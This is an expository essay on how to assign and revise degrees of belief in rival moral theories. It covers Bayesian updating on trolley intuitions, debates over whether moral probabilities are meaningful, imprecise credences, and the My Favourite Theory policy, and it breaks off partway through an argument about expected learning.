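# How to assign and justify degrees of belief in rival moral theories

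## What a degree of belief in a moral theory is for

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what one ought to do that would remain even if one knew every relevant fact. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows exactly what the money would do either way, but she still can't tell whether she must donate it, because she doesn't know how much she owes to distant strangers.

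Philosophers often advise people in Alice's position to weigh each moral theory (a general account of what makes acts right or wrong) by how strongly they believe it. The idea has a long history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, seventeenth-century Jansenists held that one ought to avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. In that tradition an opinion could count as "probable" because a respected theologian had held it. Pascal mocked this practice in his *Provincial Letters*, but it did provide a source for the weights. Modern writers, who took up the subject in earnest after Ted Lockhart's *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), have mostly not explained where the weights come from.

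### Three families and a footbridge

One imaginary case separates the main kinds of theory. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander on a footbridge over the track can save them only by pushing off a man heavy enough to stop it. The man will die if pushed. Philippa Foot started the discussion of runaway trolleys in 1967 with a driver who can steer away from five people towards one, and Judith Jarvis Thomson added the bridge in 1976. Philosophers stipulate, unrealistically, that everyone's fate is certain on each option, so that people who agree on all the facts and still disagree about pushing must be disagreeing about morality.

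Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone's equally. It is the best-known form of consequentialism, the family of theories on which rightness depends only on how good the outcomes are. One death is better than five, so the utilitarian verdict on Footbridge (the judgment of whether the act is right, wrong or permissible) is that pushing is right. Utilitarians often add that in real life nobody could be sure that a body would stop a trolley, and that people would live in fear if strangers might sacrifice them at any moment. Those are good reasons not to push anyone in real life, but neither applies in Footbridge as stipulated.

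Under deontological theories, some acts are forbidden or required regardless of what would maximise the good. Kant held that one must never treat a person merely as a means, and pushing the man off the bridge would do so because his body would be used to stop the trolley. In Foot's case, the person on the other track plays no part in saving the five, who would be just as safe if he weren't there. This is why many deontologists would let the driver steer onto that track but would still forbid the push. A deontologist can, however, allow the push if enough lives are at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory on which the ban on killing an innocent person gives way only when at least 1,000 lives are at stake, and a deontologist who held it would still refuse to push the man to save five.

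Virtue ethics begins with good character. In Rosalind Hursthouse's formulation, an act is right if it is what a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances. Most people would expect a just and compassionate person to refuse to push, and virtue ethicists tend to agree, though less firmly than a Kantian would. Some would object to being asked for a verdict, and would say more about how the bystander ought to see the man beside him and how he ought to feel about the five afterwards. That may well be a wiser response, but it makes the theory harder to weigh against the others, because people's judgments about a case do little to support or undermine a theory that has no definite verdict on it.

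### Credence

Alice might lean towards one of these families without being sure of it. A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0, certainty that a claim is false, to 1, certainty that it is true. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, represents a morally uncertain person by a function that assigns a credence to each theory she considers. These credences add up to 1 and obey the ordinary axioms of probability, which are simple and are set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*. Some philosophers doubt that a numerical credence in a moral theory means anything.

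Credences in a claim and its denial must add up to 1. Someone with credence 0.3 in utilitarianism therefore has credence 0.7 that it is false, and that 0.7 is spread over every other theory, not just deontology. Credences in mutually exclusive claims also add up, so 0.2 in one version of utilitarianism and 0.1 in a rival version make 0.3 in utilitarianism as a whole. It follows that a claim can never be more probable than something it entails. Utilitarianism entails consequentialism, so anyone with credence 0.3 in utilitarianism must have credence of at least 0.3 in consequentialism. This is easy to get wrong because a detailed and familiar theory can feel more believable than the vague family it belongs to.

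The remaining rule concerns two claims together. The probability that A and B are both true is the probability of B multiplied by the probability of A given B:

P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B)

The upright bar means "given". From this rule comes a way to revise a credence in the light of evidence.

### Bayes's theorem in odds form

Let T be a theory and E a piece of evidence. One can write the probability that both hold in two ways, as P(E | T) × P(T) or as P(T | E) × P(E). The two products are equal, so dividing by P(E) gives Bayes's theorem:

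P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / P(E)

The awkward term is P(E), the probability of the evidence all things considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that it is usually very hard to evaluate, and its rules of inference avoid it. It would be especially hard in ethics, where the evidence might be that most people find a certain act repugnant. The way round it is to write the theorem out for two rival theories and divide one line by the other. P(E) appears in both and cancels, leaving

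P(T₁ | E) / P(T₂ | E) = [P(T₁) / P(T₂)] × [P(E | T₁) / P(E | T₂)]

or in words:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior is the credence before taking the evidence into account and the posterior is the credence after. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if one theory is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is.

Arbital's *Bayes' rule* illustrates this with a murder in which Miss Scarlet starts out twice as likely as Professor Plum to be the culprit, so the odds of Plum to Scarlet are 1 : 2. The weapon turns out to be a lead pipe. If Plum were to kill someone, he would use a lead pipe about 60% of the time. If Scarlet would use one 6% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 10 : 1 in favour of Plum's guilt, and the posterior odds are 10 : 2, or 5 : 1. If nobody else could have done it, the probability that Plum did is 5/6, or about 0.83.

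That last "if" matters because the odds compare only two suspects. If the butler also had a key, 5 : 1 would no longer fix anyone's probability. Evidence also shifts the odds only if it is more likely given one suspect's guilt than the other's. If Scarlet were as fond of lead pipes as Plum, the pipe would have left the odds unchanged. Similarly, a moral judgment that is equally likely on two theories can't favour either of them, no matter how strongly people feel it.

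Detectives and doctors have an advantage over moral philosophers in setting priors. A doctor can start from the base rate, which is how common each disorder is among patients of a given kind. Moral philosophers have no comparable base rate, because no one knows what share of any group of moral theories is true.

### When the numbers change the decision

Credences matter in an example from MacAskill and colleagues, in which Harry is choosing between meat and a vegetarian dish. He thinks it unlikely that animals matter morally. If they don't, he loses only a little enjoyment by choosing the vegetarian dish, but if they do, eating meat is a grave wrong. The book compares him to a driver tempted to speed round a blind corner, who should slow down even though probably nobody is crossing.

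Harry could truthfully say it's unlikely that animals matter whether his credence that they do is 1% or 30%, but the difference can change what he orders. Suppose, for illustration, that the lost enjoyment counts as 1 and the grave wrong as 20, and that Harry multiplies each by his credence in the view on which it arises. At 1%, the risk of wrongdoing comes to 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 and the expected loss of enjoyment to 0.99, so he orders the meat. At 30%, the figures are 6 and 0.7, so he orders the vegetarian dish.

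The tipping point lies at a credence of 1/(1 + k), where k is the ratio of the larger stake to the smaller. For k = 20 it is just under 5%. For k = 1,000 it is about a tenth of one per cent, and Harry should avoid the meat whether his credence is 1% or 30%. For k = 2 it is a third, and he may eat the meat in either case. A rough credence is good enough when it lies far from the tipping point, and the trouble starts when reasonable people could put theirs on either side. (Whether one can measure the stakes of two different theories on a single scale is itself a famous problem. Harry's sums simply assume that he can.)

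### Credences as given

Writers on moral uncertainty mostly take degrees of belief in moral theories as given. In his thesis, MacAskill defines a decision as consisting of a person, a time, a set of options, a set of theories and a credence function, and he shows what the person should choose given all five. MacAskill and colleagues write that, apart from a short argument that people should be at least reasonably unsure of their moral views, their book does not discuss what credences one ought to have in moral theories. They add that the exact values don't matter and that imprecise credences would work just as well.

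The book explains how to act on credences in moral theories but leaves open how to assign them. This is a reasonable division of labour. Decision theory can likewise tell a doctor how to prescribe if two diagnoses are equally likely, while leaving the diagnosis to medicine. But someone unsure which moral theory is true has no comparable field to consult. The book also stays neutral on whether the credences that count are the ones a person actually has or the ones she ought to have, given her evidence. That neutrality is harmless when stating a general rule, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to use the rule. If actual credences count, a person brought up to be 99% certain of one theory will receive advice that mostly reflects her upbringing.

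MacAskill and colleagues do warn against extreme credences. Ethics is difficult, thoughtful people disagree about it, and human beings are generally overconfident. In the research they cite, people who claimed to be 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time. Those studies asked questions whose answers someone could look up, and MacAskill and colleagues concede that nobody can score moral beliefs this way. They suggest looking for an indirect sign of overconfidence instead. If someone is 99% confident in utilitarianism and has switched to egalitarianism a year later, she was probably overconfident. These points are a reason to avoid a credence of 0.99, but they don't help in choosing between 0.2 and 0.6.

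The exact values of credences start to matter when the same book turns to practical questions. Earlier writers had argued that moral uncertainty counts against eating meat and against abortion on almost any reasonable credences. *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill 2019) objected that such arguments are too simple, partly because moral questions interact. Harry's credence that animals matter doesn't settle what he should eat if he is also unsure whether it is good to bring into existence an animal whose life is worth living, since buying meat causes farmers to raise more animals. He needs credences in combinations of views, which he can calculate with the multiplication rule. A general rule for using credences can be stated without specific values, but Harry needs those values to apply it. The book concludes that practical answers first require "the difficult job of figuring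 out what one's credences" are or ought to be.

### An example with two theories

In a simple example, someone takes only two theories seriously, utilitarianism (U) and a deontology that forbids using people as means (D). A real list would be longer, and which theories belong on it is a separate question. She gives each theory a credence of 0.5, so the prior odds are 1 : 1. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and are not evidence about what anyone believes or should believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral uncertainty uses nearly the same set-up, with credence split evenly between classical utilitarianism and an absolute ban on killing the innocent, to ask what such a person should do. The question here is whether she should still be at 0.5 after thinking about some cases.

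Her first piece of evidence is Footbridge. When she imagines the case, pushing the man seems wrong to her. She hasn't inferred this from a theory; it is what philosophers call an intuition. The evidence to put into Bayes's theorem is that the push *seems* wrong to her, because U denies that it *is* wrong, and assuming that it is would beg the question.

Because she starts at even odds, her posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio. If her reaction is r times as probable on D as on U, her new credence in D is r/(1 + r). With r = 1 she stays at 0.5, and the larger r is, the closer her credence in D gets to 1. If D is true and her moral sense is reasonably reliable, we would expect the reaction. If U is true, the reaction is an error, but someone who grew up where shoving people is a serious offence might recoil from the push whether or not it was right. To put a number on r, she would have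 to estimate how often people like her recoil from acts that are in fact right.

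## Whether a probability for a moral theory means anything

Few people would object to a forecast that a candidate has an 83% chance of winning an election. In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Andrew Sepielli expects many more to object to the claim that utilitarianism has a 35% chance of being true. Some object to the precision. They would ask why the figure is 35% and not 34%, and might accept a range such as 20% to 50%. Others reject every value between 0 and 1 because they think a moral theory is simply true or false. If they are right, the person who started with 0.5 in utilitarianism and 0.5 in deontology made a mistake before considering any evidence.

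### Chance, frequency and evidence

"Probability" has several meanings, and Sepielli considers whether utilitarianism could have a 35% probability of being true in each sense. One is physical chance, a kind of modal chance. A radioactive atom may have a 35% chance of decaying in the next hour because it is physically possible for it to decay or not. Basic moral claims don't seem to be like this. Whether Alice must spend her £20 on bed nets depends partly on what bed nets do, but if utilitarianism is true, it would have been true however history had gone. Philosophers commonly infer that basic moral claims are necessarily true if they are true at all, and necessarily false otherwise. On this view, the chance that utilitarianism is true is either 1 or 0, so it can't be 35%.

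The probability of a moral theory can't be a frequency either. A frequency is the share of cases in which something happens, and utilitarianism isn't true in some cases and false in others. A survey might find that 35% of a population accepts it, but that only measures how common the belief is.

On the evidential reading, 35% is the degree to which the evidence supports the theory. This reading makes sense only on some views of evidence. If evidence is whatever rules out ways the world might have been, as on a view that Sepielli takes from Robert Stalnaker, there can be no evidence for or against a necessary claim. The 35% still makes sense if evidence can be anything that makes a claim more reasonable to accept, such as a reaction to Footbridge. On a related reading, the probability is the confidence a fully rational person would have. That confidence could be 35% only if such a person could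 be unsure about ethics, which is open to dispute.

### Reporting a credence and expressing it

The easiest way to make sense of a probability for a moral theory is to treat it as someone's degree of confidence in that theory. People plainly have intermediate confidence in moral claims. For example, they can suspect that consequentialism is true without being sure.

Sepielli accepts this but finds it unsatisfying, because he wants moral probabilities to bear on blame and to guide action. A Nazi doesn't escape blame by being very confident in Nazi morality. Whether he had good grounds for that confidence matters more. Theisen's psychology dissertation, *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty* (2024), describes an experiment that fits this. With James Andow, Theisen asked 251 people to choose five acts they considered wrong and to rate how blameworthy someone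 was for each. The participants then learned that the wrongdoer had held a moral view on which the act was right, and rated the blame again. Even when the wrongdoer had carefully examined the view and the available evidence was misleading, blame didn't fall significantly further than in control trials. It did tend to fall when participants thought the person wasn't at fault for holding the view.

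Someone certain that lying is wrong can be guided by the thought "lying is wrong, so I won't do it", without needing to add that she believes it. Sepielli thinks uncertain people also reason about the act rather than about their own beliefs. Harry might think "there's a fair chance that eating meat is wrong, so I'll have the vegetarian dish". That thought expresses his credence, whereas "my credence that eating meat is wrong is 0.3" reports it. Sepielli, like Seth Yalcin and Sarah Moss, uses the term "epistemic probability" for the probabilities in sentences that express credences.

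The distinction matters because one kind of sentence can be true when the other is false. "It will rain" expresses the speaker's belief, but whether it is true depends on the weather. Sepielli's *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting* (2017) uses the distinction to answer a case from Elizabeth Harman. A father begins to suspect that driving conflicts with the proper role of women and refuses to teach his teenage daughter to drive. If what he ought to do depends on his credences, his refusal may in some sense be right, which Harman thinks is absurd. Sepielli replies that the father has substantial credence in the claim about women, but the claim's epistemic probability is about zero.

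The 35% is meaningful on this reading, since it implies nothing about frequencies, possible worlds or ideally rational people. Sepielli says that when he puts the probability at zero, he is expressing his own credence, and the father would express a different one. Each can call the other mistaken, which he couldn't do if both were only describing their own minds, but this doesn't yet settle who is right. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, takes a more deflationary view, on which "the coin is .5 likely to land heads" expresses a state of mind and doesn't commit the speaker to anything about the coin.

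Sepielli gives an example of how one moral claim can make another more probable. Some philosophers oppose pushing the man in Footbridge because of the doctrine of double effect, on which intended harm is harder to justify than harm that is merely foreseen. If the doctrine is false, it becomes more likely that one ought to push him, but not certain, because the push might be wrong for some other reason, such as the causal relations between the people involved.

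### Necessary truths

The objection from necessity also raises a mathematical problem. In a common formal treatment, a claim is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. A necessary truth is true in all of them and therefore has probability 1, while a necessary falsehood has probability 0. If utilitarianism is false, and necessarily so, anyone with credence 0.35 in it has broken the rules of probability and has no way of noticing. The problem also affects the use of Bayes's theorem. The likelihood ratio in the two-theory example compares how probable the woman's recoil is on utilitarianism and on deontology. At least one of those theories is false. If it is necessarily false, its probability is 0, and calculating the probability of the recoil given that theory requires dividing by zero.

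Mathematicians face the same difficulty. Before Andrew Wiles completed his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994, a mathematician could sensibly have been confident of the theorem without being certain, even though it was necessarily true. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, pointed out in 1967 that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to calculate it to comply fully with Savage's theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. The requirement to be certain of every logical truth is called logical omniscience.

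Ian Hacking's reply, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), tied probability to what a person knows. A claim counts as possible for her until she knows that it is false, so she can give credence 1/10 to the digit's being 7 and isn't irrational for not calculating it. *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), by Daniel Garber, kept more of the standard system. It treated statements of the form "this theory entails that result" as simple units, so that a person could be certain of elementary logic and still unsure whether the entailment held. Garber wanted to explain how physicists could become more confident in general relativity when they found that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. Moral philosophers make similar discoveries when they work out what a theory they like implies about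 a familiar case.

Probability theory can accommodate ethics more easily than mathematics in one way. If the probability axioms apply to sentences and not to sets of possible worlds, they require certainty only in logical truths, and utilitarianism isn't one. A person can deny it without contradicting herself, even if she is wrong. Many philosophers think that "water is H₂O" is necessarily true as well, yet chemists had to discover it by experiment and could reasonably have doubted it beforehand. Credences in utilitarianism and deontology can likewise fall between 0 and 1, and the likelihood ratio then makes sense.

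The comparison with mathematics shows that 0.35 can be a coherent credence in a necessary claim, but it gives no reason to choose 0.35 over 0.1 for a moral theory. A credence of 1/10 that an unknown digit of π has a particular value is well supported, because the ten digits appear about equally often in the part that people have calculated, but moral theories have no such base rate.

Some philosophers would still say that certain errors are irrational however hard the subject is. Michael Titelbaum argues in *Rationality's Fixed Point* (2015) that mistakes about what rationality requires are failures of rationality. His premise is that it is irrational to have an attitude while believing that rationality forbids it. Suppose a person believes that rationality forbids an attitude that it in fact requires of her. If she holds the attitude, she goes against her own judgment, and if she doesn't,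 she violates the requirement. Either way she is irrational, so the false belief can't be part of a fully rational state of mind.

This conclusion carries over to ethics only if moral requirements are also requirements of reason, as Kant thought. Even then, it would show only that false beliefs are irrational, and a credence of 0.35 in utilitarianism isn't a belief that the theory is true or that it is false. Carr goes further and holds that even an ideally rational person can be unsure what rationality requires of her. Such a person might have equally good evidence that she is overconfident about a topic and that she is underconfident about it. It may well be irrational to take the father's view of women seriously, but that wouldn't make it irrational to be torn between utilitarianism and deontology.

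### Bets that never pay out

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who developed the theory of subjective probability in the 1920s and 1930s, connected credences with betting. On the simplest version, having credence 0.35 in a claim means treating 35p as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true. This makes credence measurable and gives a reason to obey the axioms of probability. Suppose someone has credence 0.35 in utilitarianism and 0.75 in its denial. She will pay £1.10 for a pair of tickets, one on each claim. Exactly one of them will pay £1, so she is bound to lose 10p.

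Nobody can ever settle a bet on whether utilitarianism is true, so a sensible person would pay nothing for a £1 ticket on either side, whatever she believed. One could ask instead what she would pay if an infallible oracle were going to announce the answer tomorrow. But the value of the £1 may then depend on the answer. If utilitarianism is true, the money matters morally for the well-being it can produce, perhaps for distant strangers, while on another theory she might be free to spend it on herself. The price she names would therefore reflect both her credence and her view of what money is for.

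Choices with moral stakes might reveal credences without an oracle, but they have a similar defect. Theisen imagines a gynaecologist who is 70% certain that a 12-week fetus lacks the moral status that would make an abortion wrong. Performing the abortion has a moral cost of 100 if the fetus has that status, and refusing has a cost of 40 if it doesn't. (Theisen chose the figures arbitrarily.) The expected cost is 0.3 × 100 = 30 for performing it and 0.7 × 40 = 28 for refusing, so on these figures she should refuse. If wrongly refusing had a cost of 50, the expected cost of refusing would rise to 35 and she should perform the abortion. An observer couldn't work out her credence from her choice without knowing the stakes as she saw them and assuming that she minimises expected moral cost.

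Theisen finds the same gap in psychologists' experiments on moral dilemmas, which measure how much weight people give to a moral reason but don't separate how important they think it is from how certain they are of it. In experiments by Guzmán and colleagues, participants could choose options between the utilitarian and deontological extremes, and often did. They may have believed that a compromise was the right answer or been unsure which extreme was right.

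Comparisons are more promising because they don't require anyone to reveal the truth. A person can ask herself whether she is more confident that utilitarianism is true or that a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 will be red. If she is more confident in utilitarianism when the urn holds 20 red balls, but less confident in it when the urn holds 50, her credence is between 0.2 and 0.5. The method relies on introspection, and she may have no answer for an urn with 35 red balls. Ranking the theories by likelihood would be easier but much less useful, because she could rank utilitarianism above deontology with a credence of 0.51 or 0.9, and those could lead to different decisions.

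One can also judge credences by their accuracy, meaning their closeness to the truth. The Brier score, a standard measure, counts a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0 and squares the gap between that number and the credence, so lower scores are better. A credence of 0.35 in utilitarianism scores 0.4225 if the theory is true and 0.1225 if it is false. James Joyce showed in 1998 that accuracy can support the probability axioms even when nobody knows the truth. The person with credences of 0.35 in utilitarianism and 0.75 in its denial has a total score of 0.985 if the theory is true and 0.185 if it is false. With 0.30 and 0.70, she would do better in both cases, scoring 0.98 and 0.18.

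This argument treats the truth and the falsity of utilitarianism as two open possibilities. If only necessary truth counted and utilitarianism were false, the best credence in it would be 0. The argument therefore needs something like Hacking's notion of what is possible for a person given what she knows. It also leaves a wide range of credences open, since 0.1 for utilitarianism's truth and 0.9 for its falsity are as coherent as 0.3 and 0.7.

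### Ranges instead of numbers

The urn produced a range of 20% to 50%, and some philosophers think that a rational person's credence can itself be a range. On this view, her credence in utilitarianism is the whole interval from 0.2 to 0.5, not a precise number she has failed to identify, and her credence in its denial is the interval from 0.5 to 0.8. Carr describes a model, defended by Joyce, that works like a committee whose members each have a precise credence somewhere in the interval. The person counts as more confident of one claim than of another when every member is.

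A range of credences is often precise enough for a decision. Suppose Harry's credence that animals matter runs from 20% to 50%. With stakes of 20 to 1, the whole range lies above his tipping point, so every credence in it supports ordering the vegetarian dish. With stakes of 2 to 1, the tipping point falls inside the range, so a credence of 20% supports ordering the meat and a credence of 50% supports ordering the vegetarian dish. Supporters of imprecise credences disagree about what he should do in that case.

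The usual argument for ranges is that some evidence is too vague to justify a single number. In an example that Carr takes from Adam Elga, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. A credence of 0.44 that the next object will be more toothpaste seems no better supported than 0.21 or 0.78. The evidence for and against moral theories looks at least as hard to turn into a number.

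Carr objects that the range is just as arbitrary. If the evidence can't single out 0.44, it is hard to see how it could single out the interval from 0.2 to 0.8 rather than one from 0.2 to 0.80001. Supporters of ranges could say that several intervals are permissible, but then someone who prefers precise credences can say that several numbers are too. Supporters of ranges could instead insist on the full interval from 0 to 1 whenever the objective chances are unknown, but then almost nobody could be more confident of one uncertain claim than of another. Their best reply is that the interval has vague edges, with some values in it fitting the evidence better than others. To represent this, they need to weight each value, and Carr argues that these weights are just the person's credences about which credence her evidence supports.

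Carr therefore recommends a precise credence combined with uncertainty about whether it is the right one. If the evidence doesn't determine what people ought to believe, it doesn't follow that they ought to have indeterminate beliefs. She gives the analogy of someone who promises to pay another person £100 for wearing neon yellow trousers to a lecture. If the trousers turn out to be a borderline shade, it may be indeterminate whether the promiser owes the money, but nobody has a duty to pay indeterminately.

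On this view, a precise credence can still be easy to revise. After three heads in a row, someone who knows that a coin is fair will keep her credence in heads at 0.5, while someone who started at 0.5 because she knew nothing about the coin will change hers. Likewise, a person with a credence of 0.35 in utilitarianism may be ready to revise it after one good argument. She might have reached 0.35 by thinking it equally likely that her evidence supports 0.2 and that it supports 0.5. Carr mentions a principle of David Christensen's on which she should take the average. But Carr warns that the principle isn't a procedure for setting credences, because the person may be just as unsure about the weights that go into the average.

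The two sides are closer in practice than they sound. Carr argues that rationality never requires imprecise credences, but she grants that they may describe human beings better, since there is typically no real psychological difference between a credence of 0.8 and one of 0.8000000000000001. Someone weighing moral theories can give one a range, such as 20% to 50%, and check whether her decision changes within that range. If it does, neither view determines which end she should favour.

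### Which moral facts come first

Sepielli still has a worry about his own epistemic probabilities. Relative to all the facts, every truth has probability 1. A coin that is about to land heads has a 50% chance of doing so only if one leaves out certain facts, such as how it will land. There are several sensible ways to decide what to leave out for the coin, but Sepielli doubts that they work in ethics. One could leave out facts about the future, but basic moral truths are timeless. One could leave out facts that nobody can observe, such as the coin's microscopic structure, but no moral features are too small to see. Finally, one could leave out anything at least as hard to find out as the claim in question. But many philosophers think people can know basic moral truths a priori, by thinking alone. If so, these truths may all seem equally accessible, and it is unclear why any should count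 as evidence for the others.

Sepielli suggests answering this by looking at how people acquire moral knowledge. If they acquire it through particular mechanisms, those mechanisms may make some truths easier to reach than others, even though all are in principle available to thought. He only sketches this idea, but arithmetic shows that it makes sense. The sum of 7 and 5 and a remote digit of π are both knowable a priori, but anyone can work out the sum in a moment, while the digit takes an enormous calculation.

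In arithmetic, one can judge how hard a problem is by counting the steps, but ethics has no agreed measure of that kind, and philosophers disagree about which moral truths are easy. Many would say it is more obvious that pushing the man is wrong than that any general theory is true. A utilitarian might answer that it is more obvious that everyone's well-being counts equally, and that reactions to strange cases are less trustworthy. They could agree on all the rules of probability and still disagree about what is evidence for what.

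### What people are unsure about

All this assumes that people have degrees of moral confidence. Theisen and Markus Germar found good evidence that they do, at least about particular acts. They asked 265 people to describe a situation in which they were unsure what was right, and then rate statements about their uncertainty. The answers fell into three groups: a lack of information, unclear consequences, and doubt about how to judge the facts morally.

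In a second study, 402 people judged scenarios about an oil ship in distress and a company facing public criticism. In some, they chose between two ways to reach the same goal, such as two climate policies, one of which was known to work better. In others, two goals conflicted, such as protecting the climate and keeping workers safe. Conflicts between goals mainly raised people's doubt about the moral judgment, and uncertain information mainly raised their doubt about the facts. Each change also affected the other kind of doubt, but much less after Theisen and Germar allowed for how unsure people were overall.

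These results support the view that moral uncertainty comes in degrees, but they don't show that people have credences in moral theories. A person can be fairly unsure whether a company should put safety before the climate without ever having considered utilitarianism. Theisen suggests that for most people moral uncertainty is mainly a matter of conflicting moral considerations, and less of doubt between separate moral claims.

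It isn't clear that people take their moral uncertainty to be about what is true. Theisen asked 182 people what it would mean for someone to be uncertain about questions such as whether a state may limit immigration. For the questions that participants classed as moral, they chose "does not know the objectively correct answer" only 20.2% of the time. More often they said that the person had conflicting feelings or attitudes (34.8%), didn't know her own opinion (22.9%) or didn't know what society considered correct (22.1%). In a second study with 183 people and reworded options, the share choosing the answer about objective correctness fell to 11.8% and the share choosing conflicting feelings fell by about half, so the wording clearly affected the results. Most participants came from German university mailing lists, and they had to choose from a fixed set of answers, so the exact shares may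 not hold elsewhere.

Theisen therefore advises researchers to avoid, where they can, asking about moral uncertainty in percentages or in terms of moral facts. If someone says she is 35% sure of utilitarianism, she may mean that it is 35% likely to be true or that she feels drawn to it about a third of the time. Bayes's theorem applies to the first meaning but not the second. If she means that she doesn't know her own deepest values, her uncertainty is about a contingent fact of her psychology, and a bet on that fact might one day pay out.

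## Listing the theories and deciding when two count as one

Anyone who assigns credences to rival moral theories first needs a list of theories that are mutually exclusive and together cover every possibility. Philosophers of probability call such a list a partition. Nobody can name every possible moral theory, so the list also needs an entry for theories no one has thought of yet. Even leaving that entry aside, there are many ways to divide up the theories, and a person's credences may depend on which one she chooses.

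Suppose she has no idea whether consequentialism, deontology or virtue ethics is right, so she gives each family of theories a credence of 1/3. (The numbers in this example, and in later ones without a source, are invented.) Then she remembers that consequentialism has several versions. Total utilitarianism adds up everyone's well-being, average utilitarianism divides that total by the number of people, and rights consequentialism counts rights violations among the things that make an outcome worse. If she replaces consequentialism with these three versions and treats all five entries on her list alike, each gets 1/5. Her credence in consequentialism as a whole rises from 1/3 to 3/5 just because she listed its versions separately.

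Both sets of credences are coherent, but she can't hold both at once. If she keeps her credence in consequentialism at 1/3, her credences in its three versions must add up to 1/3, perhaps at 1/9 each, so she no longer gives every entry equal credence.

John Maynard Keynes, who named the rule of equal shares the "principle of indifference" in 1921, recognised this problem. With no evidence about a book's colour, one might give a probability of 1/2 to red and 1/2 to not red. But the same reasoning gives 1/2 to black and 1/2 to blue, so the probabilities of red, black and blue add up to more than 1. Gamblers can avoid this problem because a die has six faces of the same shape. Moral theories have no such symmetry, and the number of published versions of a theory depends partly on how many philosophers have worked on it.

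The woman in the two-theory example has the same difficulty. If she had listed total and average utilitarianism separately and given each of the three entries 1/3, her odds would have started at 2 : 1 in favour of utilitarianism instead of 1 : 1. A reaction to Footbridge that was twice as probable on deontology would then have brought her only to even odds, instead of to a credence of 2/3 in deontology. She needs to base her prior on something other than the number of entries, such as how simple each theory is.

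### Acting on the favourite

The list matters even to someone who already has her credences, if she means to act on the theory she believes most, a policy known as My Favourite Theory. Gustafsson (2022) points out in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that many people already follow it, calling themselves Kantians or utilitarians and trying to live accordingly. The policy also spares them from comparing the stakes on different theories, as Harry had to do when he ordered dinner.

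Suppose someone has 60% credence in consequentialism and 40% in deontology, so her favourite theory is consequentialism. If her 60% is divided equally among total utilitarianism, average utilitarianism and rights consequentialism, each has 20% and her favourite is deontology. Under the policy, she should then follow deontology instead, even though she hasn't changed her mind about anything.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman answered this objection in *In Defence of My Favourite Theory* (2014) with a rule for telling theories apart. Two theories count as versions of the same theory if and only if the agent is certain she will never face a situation in which they prescribe different things. For example, total and average utilitarianism agree whenever the number of people is fixed, so someone certain she would never face a choice that affected how many people exist would treat them as one theory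 with 40% credence, the same as deontology.

Very few people could be certain that they will never face a choice on which total and average utilitarianism disagree, since deciding whether to have a child can be one. Because the rule requires certainty, even a tiny chance of facing such a choice is enough to split a theory, and most distinctions that philosophers draw by means of cases will survive. The rule also makes an agent's favourite theory depend on what she expects to happen in her life. If she had ruled out such choices and then took a job in population policy, total and average utilitarianism would count as separate theories, and deontology would go from a tie to a clear lead. A defender of the rule can fairly reply that she need not care about differences she will never face, but it is still odd that a change of job should make deontology her favourite.

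MacAskill's objection in his thesis concerned prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Prioritarians can disagree about how much more it matters. Suppose that someone has 4% credence in utilitarianism and 96% in prioritarianism, spread evenly over 32 versions at 3% each. For any two versions, she might one day face a choice on which they disagree, so Gustafsson and Torpman's rule treats them as 32 theories. In the choice before her now, all 32 recommend the same option, but she has to take the other one because utilitarianism recommends it, even though she is almost sure that utilitarianism is false.

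Gustafsson replies that this looks wrong for one of two reasons. The first is that she might seem to be required to choose whichever option is most likely to be right, a policy called My Favourite Option. That policy can lead to cyclic choices. Suppose three theories with equal credence rank options A, B and C as ABC, BCA and CAB. A is better than B on two of the three theories, B is better than C on two, and C is better than A on two. She would pay a little to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B, and end up where she began with less money. The second reason is that a theory with a minuscule credence should not decide the matter. This is a weaker form of the same policy and leads to the same kind of cycle, though less often.

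If one instead feels that the 32 versions belong together, Gustafsson says, there must be a principled way of grouping theories, and My Favourite Theory can adopt it. This is logically fair, but he leaves someone else to find the principle. He adds that the policy may be right to count against theories with an arbitrary element, such as the exact extra weight that prioritarians give to the worse off, because arbitrariness is a fault in a theory. This seems to me his weakest reply, because the woman's 96% credence already took account of prioritarianism's faults, and splitting it into 32 parts penalises the view a second time.

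Christian Tarsney has proposed a coarser version of the policy, in which we first combine theories into groups whose values can be compared with one another and then follow the most plausible group. That would probably solve the prioritarian's problem, but it would also bring back comparisons between theories wherever they are possible.

### A plan that is worse on every theory

Gustafsson has since given up My Favourite Theory because of a new argument about people who expect to learn something. He still regards individuation as a minor worry.

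A woman starts with credence 0.5 in each of two theories, T₁ and T₂. She knows that a new paper makes a strong case for one of them, but she doesn't know which. Reading it will raise her credence in that theory to, say, 0.6. She will then choose between two options, Up and Down. Down has a value of 4 on both theories. Up has a value of 5 on the theory that the paper supports and 1 on the other. Whichever theory the paper supports will be her favourite, so according to My Favourite Theory, she should choose Up.

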